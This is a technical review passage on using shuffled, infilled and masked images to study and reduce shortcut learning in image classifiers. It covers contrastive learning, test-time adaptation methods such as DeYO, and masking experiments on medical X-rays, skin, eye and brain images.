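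The gains don't show which feature is responsible for them. Training against infilled images, which keep mostly background, helps about as much as training against shuffled images, which keep pieces of everything. Accuracy also varied by at most half a point across patch sizes from 16 to 96 pixels, though some of the gains are no larger than that. A 96-pixel patch can hold a dog's whole face, so a classifier trained against such patches is learning to disregard more than texture.

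Training with either loss reduced accuracy on shuffled images to close to chance, but raised OOD accuracy by only about a point. If features that survive shuffling were the main obstacle to robustness, one would expect a larger improvement.

The classifier may have learned to detect the damage, for instance from the unnatural edges between patches, and to change its answer only then, while still using texture in intact photographs as before. The evidence suggests that its use of texture decreased somewhat, but much less than the fall to chance would imply. On pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, the baseline chose the texture in 71.7% of the cases where it chose either. After training with rotated patches and the uniform loss, the share was 66.5%.

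A near-chance score on shuffled images is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has stopped using the features that survive shuffling, at least if it was trained on shuffled images. In the first experiment, the frozen classifier's accuracy on corrupted images was informative because nobody had trained the classifier to lower it.

### Damaged images in contrastive learning

Ge, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics*, applied a similar idea to networks that learn without labels, and their results help with both open questions: whether the network merely detects the damage, and whether the surviving features are spurious. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same photograph and dissimilar ones to different photographs. Ge and colleagues added a damaged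 version of each photograph to the set from which its representation should differ. For one image, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{z\cdot z_p/\tau}}{e^{z\cdot z_p/\tau} + e^{\alpha\, z\cdot z_d/\tau} + \sum_{n} e^{z\cdot z_n/\tau}},$$

where $z$ is the representation of the image, $z_p$ that of its other copy, $z_d$ that of the damaged version and each $z_n$ that of a different photograph. The constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity, and a larger $\alpha$ means a stronger penalty for resembling the damaged version.

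Two methods produce the damaged images. The texture-based method takes one patch from the centre of the image and one from a random place, then uses a texture-synthesis program to expand them into a full picture of, say, fur and grass. The patch-based method samples many patches from random locations and tiles them. It draws a new patch size between 16 and 72 pixels each time, partly to make it harder for the network to rely on the regular grid of patch edges.

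The table shows results, averaged over three runs, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and on altered versions of it. The baseline is MoCo-v2, a standard contrastive method.

| Damaged versions in training | Photographs | Blur, noise etc. | Sketches | Artistic renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (MoCo-v2) | 77.9% | 43.1% | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| texture-based, $\alpha = 2$ | 77.8% | 43.6% | 29.1% | 33.4% |
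| patch-based, $\alpha = 2$ | 79.4% | 45.1% | 31.8% | 34.8% |
| patch-based, $\alpha = 3$ | 75.6% | 44.5% | 34.0% | 36.9% |

On the full ImageNet set, patch-based versions gave smaller gains, about 1 point on sketches and renditions and 0.3 points on photographs. These results come from a single run.

Training with tiled patches taught the network more than how to spot the grid. As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 3, the average similarity between a photograph and its tiled version fell from 0.40 to 0.16. Its similarity to the texture-based version fell almost as much, from 0.41 to 0.19, although that version has no grid and was not used in training. This is better evidence of a change in the features than a near-chance score on the kind of image used in training. The result may not apply to the transformers in the 2021 experiments, which used a different loss and a fixed patch size.

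The results with $\alpha = 3$ help show whether the surviving features are spurious. The stronger penalty helped further with sketches and renditions but lowered accuracy on photographs. The drop on photographs is weak evidence that the features are genuine, since a classifier that gives up a spurious cue also loses accuracy wherever the cue still holds. The dog breeds in ImageNet provide better evidence. With $\alpha = 3$, the share of dog pictures classified as some kind of dog hardly changed, from 97.8% to 97.7%, but the share with the right breed fell from 72.9% to 67.6%. The network could still recognise a dog by its shape but had lost some of what distinguishes one breed from another, and a dog's coat is a genuine part of that distinction.

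Ge and colleagues found the same for other classes. A standard network classified dishrags and plaques quite accurately from synthesised texture alone.

In one experiment, the surviving feature, colour, was clearly a shortcut. Contrastive methods normally vary the colours of a photograph's copies, because otherwise the network can match them by colour without learning anything about the object. Ge and colleagues left out this step and got 70.4% accuracy. Adding patch-based versions, which keep the original colours, raised it to 76.4%. The penalty worked well here because the researchers knew in advance that matching by colour was a shortcut.

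### When the local detail is the label

In some tasks, the objects in an image are a potential distraction rather than what the label refers to. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) trained a classifier to name the image generator that produced a picture. When trained and tested on shuffled images, the classifier was 99.4% accurate with 32-pixel patches and 92.5% accurate with 8-pixel patches. The label refers to the generator's traces, which are small and spread over the whole image, so shuffling preserves them while removing the objects.

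*When Semantics Regulate* (2025) shuffles image patches to help detect AI-generated images with CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. Shuffling weakens the influence of what the picture shows and preserves the artefacts left by the generator. Detection worked best with patches of 14 to 16 pixels. According to the paper, smaller patches disturb the meaning too little and larger ones destroy the artefacts. One would expect the reverse, since smaller patches scramble a picture more thoroughly, so the finding that there is a best size is better supported than the paper's explanation for it.

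### Choosing which test images to learn from

A 2024 method uses shuffled images in test-time adaptation, where a trained classifier keeps adjusting itself to the unlabelled images it receives in use. Tent, which most later methods build on, adjusts a small set of parameters to lower the entropy of the classifier's predictions. Entropy is low when one class has nearly all the probability, so this makes the predictions more confident. If a confident prediction is wrong, the adjustment reinforces the error.

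Such errors are common when the classifier relies on a spurious feature. *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) found that in the worst group of Waterbirds, the most confident quarter of predictions was the least accurate. Maps of the image regions behind these predictions showed that the wrong ones depended more on the background and the correct ones more on the bird.

The paper's method, DeYO ("Destroy Your Object"), therefore adds a second check. It shuffles the patches of each test image and measures how far the probability of the predicted class $\hat{y}$ drops:

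$$\text{drop} = p_{\hat{y}}(x) - p_{\hat{y}}(x_{\text{shuffled}}).$$

Suppose the classifier gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.95. If the probability is 0.90 after the image is shuffled, the drop is only 0.05, so the prediction probably came from the water, and DeYO doesn't learn from this image. If the probability falls to 0.40, the drop is 0.55, and DeYO uses the image. The threshold for the drop works best between 0.2 and 0.3. Among the images it keeps, DeYO gives more weight to those with a larger drop and lower entropy. The classifier never trains on the shuffled copies. They only affect which intact images it trains on and how much weight each one gets, much as in NURD.

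On Waterbirds, DeYO raised worst-group accuracy from 64.9% to 73.9%, while Tent lowered it to 54.1%. On handwritten digits with misleading colours, DeYO raised worst-group accuracy from 20.1% to 67.4%. Its advantage was much smaller on ImageNet-C, where it averaged 48.6% and EATA, a method that selects images by entropy without shuffling, averaged 47.8%. In a test with heavy noise, the original classifier correctly classified 49.1% of the images that passed both checks and 33.5% of those that passed only the entropy check. The second check therefore improved the selection, although the classifier was still wrong on about half of the selected images.

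Shuffling patches worked better than shuffling pixels or covering the centre, and a 4 by 4 grid worked best. That grid gives coarse 56-pixel patches on a 224-pixel image, and the bird experiments found that nearly two thirds of the bird signal survives at that size. Coarse patches may suit DeYO because it relies on differences between images. If the shuffle were so fine that the classifier failed on every image, every prediction would drop and the check would exclude nothing. Patches of 56 pixels also don't line up with the 16-pixel squares of a ViT-B/16, so some of that model's drop would come from misalignment and be unrelated to the object.

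DeYO shuffles new images and treats a prediction that changes easily as a good sign. Kumar's method perturbs images from the network's own training set and uses flipped predictions to find the ones that contradict a spurious cue. The two are compatible because the meaning of a changed prediction depends on the kind of damage and on whether the network was trained on the image.

### What came after DeYO

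Later methods keep the shuffle but rely on it less. In *MixTTA*, Jung (2026) places DeYO in a line from Tent to newer methods such as COME, which counters overconfidence, and ReCAP, which measures confidence over a region of similar features instead of a single prediction.

The most relevant successor is DualTTA, by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation*. They point out that some correct predictions depend on texture or fine detail, which shuffling preserves, so a small drop after shuffling can be misleading. DualTTA therefore adds the opposite test, changing an image's style by slightly altering the average and spread of the network's early features, which should leave the object recognisable. It then raises the network's confidence in predictions that survive the change of style but not the shuffle, and lowers it for those that survive the shuffle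 but not the change of style.

Nguyen and colleagues ran the method with each test alone. PACS and Office-Home are collections that show the same objects in different styles, such as photographs, paintings and clip art.

| Test used to select images | Coloured digits | PACS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| shuffling only | 79.2% | 74.5% | 59.7% |
| change of style only | 74.6% | 75.8% | 61.2% |
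| both | 82.1% | 76.0% | 61.5% |
| no adaptation | 63.5% | 72.3% | 59.1% |

Shuffling is the better test for the digits, where shape defines the label and colour is misleading. For the collections with different styles, it adds only 0.2 to 0.3 points to the other test. DeYO scored 59.1% on Office-Home, no better than leaving the classifier unchanged. These results would be expected if the features that survive shuffling are spurious in the digit task and partly genuine in the other two.

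In the same study, EATA beat DeYO on ImageNet-C with all three networks, by less than a point with one and by nearly 12 points with another, which reverses the order reported in DeYO's own paper. The results of adaptation methods depend heavily on the set-up, so DeYO's small lead in that paper should carry little weight. Its advantage on data with a strong spurious cue is larger and has held up better. On Waterbirds, Nguyen and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 72.0% for DeYO and 72.5% for DualTTA, compared with 62.9% without adaptation.

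DeYO's accuracy can vary considerably with the random seed. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, ran it five times on blurred images, one image at a time, changing only the seed. The final entropy stayed between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. To address this, they adapt several copies of the adjustable parameters in parallel, encouraging them to differ, and combine their predictions.

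Another weakness is that the classifier is used to check its own predictions. If it is badly wrong about an image, its response to the shuffled copy may be just as unreliable. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this a self-referential loop in *Sparse MLLM Anchors, Dense Adaptation*. Their method still applies DeYO's check, after a confidence test that takes less compute, but it also has a few of the test images described by a separate model that handles both images and text. This model describes the object and distractions such as style and viewpoint, without receiving the classifier's predictions or its list of classes.

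The check can also fail completely on a new task. *Should This Case Be Adapted?* (2026) applied it to medical scans, where the model labels each pixel as part of an organ or as background. The researchers had planned to average the drop over all pixels, but with that rule the method selected none of the 2,434 heart slices or 1,050 prostate slices at any step, so the model never changed. This is probably because most pixels in such a scan are background and remain background after shuffling, which keeps the average drop below the threshold. After seeing the data, the researchers switched to averaging over the organ's pixels only.

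## Masking the diagnostic region in medical images

Unlike a bird in a photograph, which can be anywhere, the heart on a frontal chest X-ray is always near the middle, so one black square can hide it in every image. Many of the misleading cues lie outside that area. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) lists several that earlier studies found, including text markers, chest drains, surgical ink on the skin and traces of the scanner type. Masking is therefore an obvious semantic corruption for medical images, and researchers have used it in two ways. Puli and colleagues masked the helper's images to make the final classifier more robust. Most other studies masked the classifier's own images to measure how well it does when the relevant organ is hidden.

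### Hiding the heart from the helper

Puli and colleagues used NURD to detect enlarged hearts in X-rays from MIMIC and CheXpert, two collections from different hospitals. In the 18,000 training images, 90% of the enlarged hearts come from MIMIC and 90% of the healthy cases come from CheXpert. The 1,000 test images reverse this relationship. They chose enlarged hearts because pneumonia, the condition in the original NURD experiments, was hard to detect even when the method received the hospital's identity.

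The table gives accuracy on the flipped test. For each corruption with several settings, the first figure is for the setting that did best on validation data.

| Helper's images | OOD accuracy (± standard error) | Range over all settings | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| central mask | 78.7% ± 0.3 | 73.6–78.7% | 82% |
| shuffled patches | 77.0% ± 1.2 | 74.3–77.0% | 71% |
| frequency filter | 76.0% ± 0.6 | 71.3–76.0% | 65% |
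| intensity filter | 71.0% ± 1.0 | 57.1–71.0% | 35% |
| Gaussian noise | 69.0% ± 1.9 | 62.3–69.0% | 23% |
| random crops | 59.9% ± 2.1 | one setting | below zero |
| known hospital | 81.7% ± 0.3 | – | 100% |
| none (ordinary training) | 65.3% ± 1.1 | – | 0% |

Mask size affects accuracy here, though it didn't for the birds. Accuracy was 73.6% with a mask of 112 pixels, 77.2% with 140, 78.3% with 168 and 78.7% with 196, and the difference in accuracy between the smallest and largest masks is more than six standard errors. A plausible cause is that an enlarged heart is mainly a wide one, and only masks wider than 154 pixels hide the whole heart, while smaller ones leave its edges visible. But a larger mask presumably also makes the helper weaker in general, so the trend supports the loss-of-content explanation without proving it.

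Noise closed 73% of the gap for birds but only 23% here. Puli and colleagues explained the bird result by arguing that noise hides small things more than large ones. That explanation predicts the lower figure here, because a heart is large. If the heart fills 10,000 pixels, noise with variance 4 leaves an error of about 0.02 in its average brightness (on a scale from 0 to 1), so the helper can still find it. The explanation is more credible because it fits this result without having been designed for it. But noise may also hide a scanner's fine traces, which would lower the score too.

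The intensity filter did worse than ordinary training at its two highest thresholds. Accuracy was 71.0% at a threshold of 0.1, 68.0% at 0.2, 62.0% at 0.3 and 57.1% at 0.4. In the paper's illustration, the filter blackens every pixel brighter than the threshold, so a higher threshold removes less of the image. If the experiment used the same convention, the two settings that did worse than ordinary training were the ones that left the most of the heart visible.

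The theory supports this reading, because a helper with no useful information would leave NURD level with ordinary training, at about 65%. A result well below that suggests that the helper still used the heart, so the weights trained the classifier to ignore it. But only the result at 0.4 is more than two standard errors below ordinary training. Random crops, which leave the heart intact whenever they contain it, did about as badly.

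The best mask is still three points below the result with known hospitals, a gap much larger than the error. One possible reason is that the mask hides some of the spurious features along with the heart. Puli and colleagues mention that only some scanners render the air in the lungs as white, and the mask covers most of the lungs. Another possible reason is that the visible 14-pixel-wide frame still contains signs of heart disease. The researchers measured how much of the bird survives shuffling but made no such measurement for the heart.

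### X-rays without lungs

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) made this kind of measurement on the classifier's own images in *Mask of truth*. They used 93,203 chest X-rays from the PadChest collection and trained networks to detect five conditions: an enlarged heart, pneumonia, collapsed lung tissue, air around the lungs and fluid around the lungs.

The researchers prepared five versions of the dataset. One has intact images, one has the lungs blacked out along their exact outline, and one has everything except the lungs blacked out. The other two repeat the masking with a rectangular box instead of the exact outline. They trained separate networks on each version and tested them on all five, so the results cover performance on corrupted images both with and without retraining on them.

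They report the area under the curve (AUC) instead of accuracy. The AUC is the probability that the network gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC does not depend on how common the condition is or on the threshold for a positive result, which makes it convenient for rare diseases.

The networks did surprisingly well even when the lungs were hidden. For fluid around the lungs, networks trained and tested on the same version of the images had AUCs between 0.85 and 0.93 across all versions. With a box over the lungs, the lowest AUC among the five conditions was 0.74, for pneumonia.

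An AUC of 0.5 is too low a baseline for these figures. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 0.72 for fluid, 0.77 for an enlarged heart and 0.60 for pneumonia. Shoulders, ribs and the edge of the image may reveal some of these facts, so part of the performance on images with the lungs masked probably reflects who the patients are and how the hospital took the X-rays. Models given the masked images still score above this baseline, so the images must contain other predictive information.

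For all five conditions, the networks trained on intact X-rays did better on images without lungs than on images of the lungs alone. With exact lung outlines, their AUC on lungs alone was near or below 0.5 for three conditions. These scores don't establish that the networks ignored the lungs, because they were tested without retraining, and lungs on a black background are unlike anything in their training data. Networks trained on lungs alone did well on such images, so the images do contain diagnostic information.

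Sourget and colleagues also asked a radiology resident with five years of experience to read 75 X-rays. The images without lungs contained 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident found two. One was an enlarged heart, which remains visible when only the lungs are blacked out. This is fair evidence that the networks were not using the signs doctors look for, but weaker evidence that they were using a shortcut, because networks can use genuine information that people can't see. Achara and colleagues point out that networks can classify sex and race from brain scans, although clinicians generally can't identify the features involved.

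### Skin images without the lesion

The same approach had produced an equally odd result for skin cancer five years earlier. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) removed information about the lesion in three steps, retraining and retesting a network after each one. They first blacked out the lesion but kept its silhouette. They then covered the silhouette with a box to hide whether the border was regular. Finally, they enlarged every smaller box to 250 by 250 pixels, about 70% of the 299-by-299 image, to hide the size of most lesions.

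Performance dropped with each step but stayed well above chance. Even with the largest boxes, the AUC was higher than the 0.67 that 157 German dermatologists had achieved on intact images in an earlier study. As a check, the researchers trained and tested the network on completely black images, and the AUC was 0.5, as expected.

The comparison with dermatologists is weaker evidence than it seems, because they judged a different set of 100 images. One of the two datasets in the 2019 study comes from a teaching atlas, whose cases seem to be much easier. A standard seven-point checklist scores 0.917 on them. The comparison with chance is more informative, and performance stayed above chance when the researchers trained on one dataset and tested on the other. A cue that works in both datasets can't be specific to one of them, although Bissoto and colleagues suspect that the two share the same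 bias.

A follow-up, *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset* (2020), tried masks that preserve the lesion's shape. Images masked this way gave no better accuracy than images without clinically meaningful information.

### When the mask gives the answer away

A mask that follows an organ's outline removes the organ's pixels but still shows its shape. In the stepwise skin experiment, a tight black box over the lesion gives a clue to the diagnosis, because melanomas tend to be larger than harmless moles. The fixed box mostly solves this problem, but Bissoto and colleagues left boxes larger than 250 pixels unchanged, so the largest lesions could still stand out.

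The eye photographs in *Mask of truth* are a subtler case. The researchers trained networks to detect glaucoma in 1,345 pictures of the back of the eye, taken with three types of camera. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, particularly from the size of the cup at its centre relative to the whole disc. The table gives the AUC for networks trained and tested on the same version of the images.

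| Visible part of the eye | AUC for glaucoma |
|---|---|
| everything | 0.68 |
| disc only, exact outline | 0.78 |
| disc only, box | 0.64 |
| everything except the disc, exact outline | 0.58 |
| everything except the disc, box | 0.44 |

Unlike the X-ray networks, these networks seem to rely on the diagnostic region, since they perform near chance without the disc and best with the disc alone. But the exact outline gives an AUC 0.14 higher than the box, although the box shows at least as much of the eye. The outline reveals the size of the disc, which on its own is not a sign of glaucoma. To test whether the networks used disc size, Sourget and colleagues enlarged the masks for only one group of patients, either the healthy or the sick. The AUC of the disc-only networks rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement they tried.

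So the networks relied heavily on the size of the visible area, and the clean pattern in the table is partly an artefact of the masks. The dataset may have contributed to this, because five experts supplied both the diagnoses and the outlines, and an expert who suspects glaucoma might draw the disc a little differently.

In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of leakage directly. Skull-stripping is a routine step in which software blacks out everything in a scan except the brain. The researchers used 990 scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease and 990 of healthy people of similar age and sex. A network trained on whole scans had an AUC of 0.71, and one trained on skull-stripped scans had an AUC of 0.82.

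They then made every point in the scans either black or white, which removes the contrast between grey and white matter. The networks performed almost as well as before on cut-out brains, with an AUC between 0.78 and 0.82 depending on the brightness threshold. At the lowest threshold, where a cut-out brain is close to a plain silhouette, the AUC was 0.78, compared with only 0.63 for scans in which the brain had not been cut out. The contour that the software drew was apparently enough for most of the performance.

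Tinauer and colleagues call this a shortcut, but whether it is one depends on what counts as true content. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so brain volume is a genuine sign of the disease and would be a semantic feature in the sense used here. The leak is still a serious problem for masking as a test, because if a network can recognise the disease from the hole where the brain was, good performance without the brain is not evidence of a hospital trace.

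### Telling the sources apart

If a model performs above chance when the organ is masked, the images still contain information about the label. That information may come from a shortcut such as the hospital's scanner, from signs of disease outside the mask, or from the outline of the mask. Fluid can collect beyond the exact outline of the lungs, so a model that does well on X-rays with the lungs masked may be partly using real signs of disease. A box-shaped mask makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

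The result also does not prove that a classifier trained on intact images uses this information. Such a classifier can rely on the organ instead, which a network trained on masked images cannot do.

Duplicated images can inflate performance as well. Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, tested six networks on a public collection of brain scans in which 36% of the test images had a near-duplicate in the training data. On intact images, accuracy was 94.5% to 95.6% over the whole test set but only 90.3% to 91.7% on images free of duplicates and shared patients. A duplicate may be recognisable from its background, so duplicates could also inflate accuracy in a test with the brain removed. Almost all the scans without a tumour come from one of the datasets the collection combines, which is another possible shortcut.

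Once duplicates are gone, several checks can in principle distinguish between shortcuts, disease signs and mask outlines. The table shows how we would expect a model trained on masked images to behave if only one of the three were present.

| Check | Shortcut | Disease sign outside the mask | Outline of the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| train on black-and-white silhouettes of the mask | chance | chance | above chance |
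| use one fixed mask, large enough for every patient | little change | little change | falls to chance |
| balance hospitals, scanners and patient groups across labels | falls to chance | little change | little change |
| test at a new hospital with the same masking | usually falls | little change | usually little change |

The silhouette check is easy to run and would have caught the problem with the optic discs. Balancing medical data is like testing on bird images in which bird type and background are uncorrelated, and it works only for shortcuts that somebody has recorded. A larger mask may also hide signs of disease near the organ, so if performance falls after switching to a fixed mask, the cause could be the loss of either the silhouette or those signs.

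Sourget and colleagues tested their networks on images from other hospitals, but they gave intact X-rays to the networks trained on masked ones, so both the hospital and the masking changed. For fluid around the lungs, the AUC was 0.58 after training with a box over the lungs, 0.53 after training on the lungs alone and 0.72 after training on intact images. Both masked groups may have done poorly simply because they had never been trained on intact images. A shortcut that didn't transfer would also fit the 0.58, but the networks trained on the lungs alone did even worse.

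Some newer checks avoid blacking out parts of the image, which can itself distort the results. *RoentMod* (2025) describes an editor that adds or removes a finding in a chest X-ray without changing the rest of the image. If a classifier still predicts fluid after the fluid has been removed, it must have relied on something else. The test is only as reliable as the editor, which must change the finding without changing the features that usually accompany it.

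Achara and colleagues instead compare which image regions most influence the predictions of three models: the classifier suspected of using a shortcut, a classifier trained on balanced data, and a model that predicts the suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex. If the suspected classifier relies on the same regions as the attribute predictor, and more so than the balanced classifier does, it is probably using the attribute as a shortcut. This evidence is correlational, and this method too requires the attribute to be recorded.

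These methods can also reveal that a classifier uses both kinds of cue. In the X-ray study, maps of influential regions showed that a network used both a pacemaker and the heart itself as evidence of an enlarged heart. Masking only one of the two would give a misleading picture of such a network.

### Why masking alone cannot explain an OOD gain

An OOD gain is the difference in performance between two classifiers on intact images from a new distribution. Retraining a model on masked images can show that a shortcut was available to both classifiers, but not that the better one stopped using it, because the result depends only on the dataset and the retrained model. Performance on masked images without retraining does differ between the two classifiers, but a drop may only reflect how each one reacts to a black square.

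Explaining a gain requires changing something in training and measuring the effect on intact images. The heart experiment does this by changing the size of the helper's mask while keeping the final classifier's images the same. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, also changed the training method and compared the resulting classifiers under different strengths of the spurious association. One of their tasks was to detect fluid around the lungs when the patient's sex was the misleading cue. The best results came from balancing the data and training the network to represent the diagnosis and the misleading cue separately. The representations differed in ways that couldn't be seen from the classification scores, so a network may still encode the shortcut even after a successful intervention.

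Unlike the bird experiment, the heart experiment has no run with a helper trained on intact images. The closest substitute is the helper given the weakest noise (variance 0.01), which should leave an X-ray almost unchanged. With that helper, NURD scored 62.3% (standard error 3.7 points), no improvement over ordinary training.

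## What else moves accuracy on corrupted images

Accuracy on shuffled images depends on the number of classes, the network and the amount of training data, as well as on how much content the shuffle leaves behind. A graph of accuracy against patch size is therefore not a direct measurement of the remaining content. A corruption can also add features, such as the edges between shuffled patches, and a network may be more accurate if its training included similar damage. Some of these effects are large enough to change the conclusion.

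### How to read a curve

The horizontal axis shows the strength of the corruption. Puli and colleagues use patch size, while other papers use the number of patches per side, which increases with the strength of the corruption. Converting between them requires the image size.

Accuracy on corrupted images means little without the chance level, which is the accuracy of the best guess that ignores the image. Chance is the share of the most common class, or one divided by the number of classes if all are equally common. More than three quarters of the original Waterbirds training images show landbirds, so a model could score over 75% on a test set with the same mix even if every image were blank. Researchers can check the chance level by training on randomly reassigned labels. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* reports accuracy between 25.0% and 26.6% in such a check with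 four classes.

To compare datasets with different chance levels, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, rescale accuracy so that chance becomes 0 and accuracy on intact images becomes 1:

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{corrupted}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{intact}} - A_{\text{chance}}}.$$

Adjusting for chance matters most when there are few classes. On the decorrelated bird images, accuracy fell from 86% to 57% at patch size 7, which rescales to 19%. Dividing 57 by 86 instead gives 66%, which would suggest that the corruption left most of the bird intact. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, chance is 0.1% and the two calculations give nearly the same result.

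Rescaling also enlarges the sampling error, from 1.7 points to almost 5 on the bird images. Rescaled accuracy also differs from the fraction of information that remains. At patch size 56, the bird model was 73% accurate, or 64% on the rescaled axis. If its errors were equally common for both types of bird, its answers gave 0.16 bits of information about the label, which is only 38% of the 0.42 bits for intact images. Both scales put the patch sizes in the same order, but any claim about what share of the bird remains depends on the scale.

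Retrained accuracy above chance shows that the corrupted images contain information about the label, and frozen accuracy above chance shows that the classifier can use it. Low scores of either kind are harder to interpret.

### What a model can extract

Low accuracy after retraining doesn't prove that the altered images have lost all information about their labels. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) relates the accuracy obtainable after retraining to the mutual information between the images and the labels, which is how much seeing an image reduces uncertainty about its label. But a real network may fall well short of the best possible model.

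Rearranging the pixels of every image in the same fixed order destroys no information, because anyone who knows the order can reverse it. A convolutional network would probably still do much worse, since it combines neighbouring pixels and the rearrangement separates pixels that were next to each other.

The theory of usable information deals with this by measuring information relative to a family of models $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear models or all networks of a certain design:

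$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f(Y)\big] - \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f(Y \mid X)\big].$$

The first term is the lowest average loss that a model in the family can reach without the image $X$, and the second is the lowest it can reach with the image. The difference measures how much the image helps that family predict the label $Y$.

For example, let the label be 1 if two fair coin tosses differ and 0 if they match. The two tosses determine the label, so they carry one bit of information about it. But the best logistic regression on the tosses gives every case a probability of 50%, so the usable information for that family is zero. A small neural network can use the whole bit. Logistic regression can too if the tosses are first replaced with a single number that records whether they match. This step increases the usable information,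 although processing never increases mutual information.

Hooker and colleagues mention the same possibility for inputs whose removal leaves accuracy unchanged. Such an input may have been informative, but in a form the model could not use, as when a linear model receives a feature that has a non-linear relation to the label.

The study of image generators shows that the model and the training data can change accuracy a lot even without corruption. A ResNet-50 named the right generator for 61% of new pictures when trained on 10 pictures per generator, and for all of them when trained on 3,200 per generator, though the pictures were equally informative in both cases. Among other designs, a network with only two convolutional layers reached 98.8%, while linear classifiers on the features of two large pretrained models, DINOv2 and CLIP, reached 88.5% and 90.8%.

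The 57% that Puli and colleagues measured at patch size 7 is therefore evidence about one kind of network and one training set. A larger network, or the same one trained on more images, might recover more of the bird. This is less of a problem for the NURD experiment, because a real helper can only use what it can extract. If the helper and the test model have similar designs and similar amounts of data, the test roughly measures what the helper can extract, but it would be a poor guide to a much stronger helper.

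A useful precaution is to check that the same network can learn some known cue from the same corrupted images. If it can't learn even the background from shuffled patches, its failure to learn the bird is weak evidence that shuffling removed the bird's features.

### People and networks on the same shuffle

Burgert and colleagues compared people and frozen networks on 800 photographs from 16 everyday categories. Twenty participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, then chose a category or a button marked "not clear". No participant saw the same photograph in more than one version.

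The table gives accuracy on shuffled images as a percentage of accuracy on intact ones. These are plain ratios, without a correction for chance.

| Observer | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| people | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a recent convolutional network) | 95% | 65% |
| ViT (a vision transformer) | 93% | 64% |
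| CLIP (a transformer trained with captions) | 96% | 76% |

A 6 by 6 shuffle cuts the photograph into 36 patches, each about 37 pixels wide, and people still recognised most of the objects. So the 72% that the standard ResNet-50 lost can't measure how much content the shuffle destroyed. The result also qualifies the common assumption that people can't recognise shuffled photographs. These participants had only 16 options and fairly easy pictures, but a shuffle this coarse clearly leaves a lot of the object intact.

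Automatic measures of shape can suggest that shuffling an image makes the object unrecognisable. When Burgert and colleagues compared the edges in intact and shuffled images, similarity fell to 0.18 on a scale where an unchanged image scores 1. However, the measure compares edges at the same position in both images, so moving an intact object sideways would also lower the score. The low score therefore shows that the arrangement changed, but it doesn't show that the object became unrecognisable.

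The gaps between people and networks depend partly on scoring. Burgert and colleagues counted a network's answer as correct only if the right category had a total probability above 0.5. When they took the most probable category as the answer instead, the standard ResNet-50 rose from 28% to 36% and ConvNeXtV2 from 65% to 75%, almost the human level. The stricter rule may be fairer, since people could also decline to answer. The choice of photographs matters too, because the researchers selected most of them based on a ResNet-50's confidence on the intact versions. But a ResNet-50 kept an average of 24% on the full set of ImageNet classes after the same shuffle, so the selection probably did not cause the large drop.

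CLIP's high score doesn't necessarily mean it ignores arrangement. In the anagram tests by Doshi and colleagues, transformers trained with captions were among the best at using arrangement.

### The edges between patches

Shuffling creates straight edges where unrelated patches meet. A network trained on ordinary photographs may react to these edges even if it could otherwise identify the object from its parts. Burgert and colleagues tested this by shuffling an image, copying only the two-pixel-wide strips along the patch borders, and pasting them onto the intact image. The parts of the object stay in place, but the grid is visible. An 8 by 8 grid covers about 12% of a 224-pixel image.

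The last column of the table divides the loss from the edges alone by the loss from the full shuffle.

| Network | Grid | Accuracy kept, edges only | Accuracy kept, full shuffle | Edge loss as share of full loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 4 by 4 | 81% | 55% | 42% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 8 by 8 | 54% | 7% | 49% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 4 by 4 | 87% | 84% | 80% |
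| ResNet-50, modern training | 8 by 8 | 55% | 34% | 68% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 4 by 4 | 96% | 86% | 30% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 8 by 8 | 91% | 35% | 14% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that edges alone do not explain the drop, and this is true of every row. At an 8 by 8 grid, however, edges could account for about half of the drop in the standard ResNet-50, two thirds in the ResNet-50 with modern training, and only about a seventh in ConvNeXtV2. ConvNeXtV2 and the modern ResNet-50 score almost the same on shuffled images at that grid, 35% and 34%, but apparently for quite different reasons.

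These shares are rough because the losses from rearrangement and from edges may not simply add. If they do, rearrangement alone would leave the standard ResNet-50 with 53% of its accuracy at an 8 by 8 grid. If the edges instead remove a fixed proportion of the remaining accuracy, rearrangement alone would leave it with 13%. The pasted strips also interrupt the object's contours slightly, so part of the loss attributed to edges is a loss of shape.

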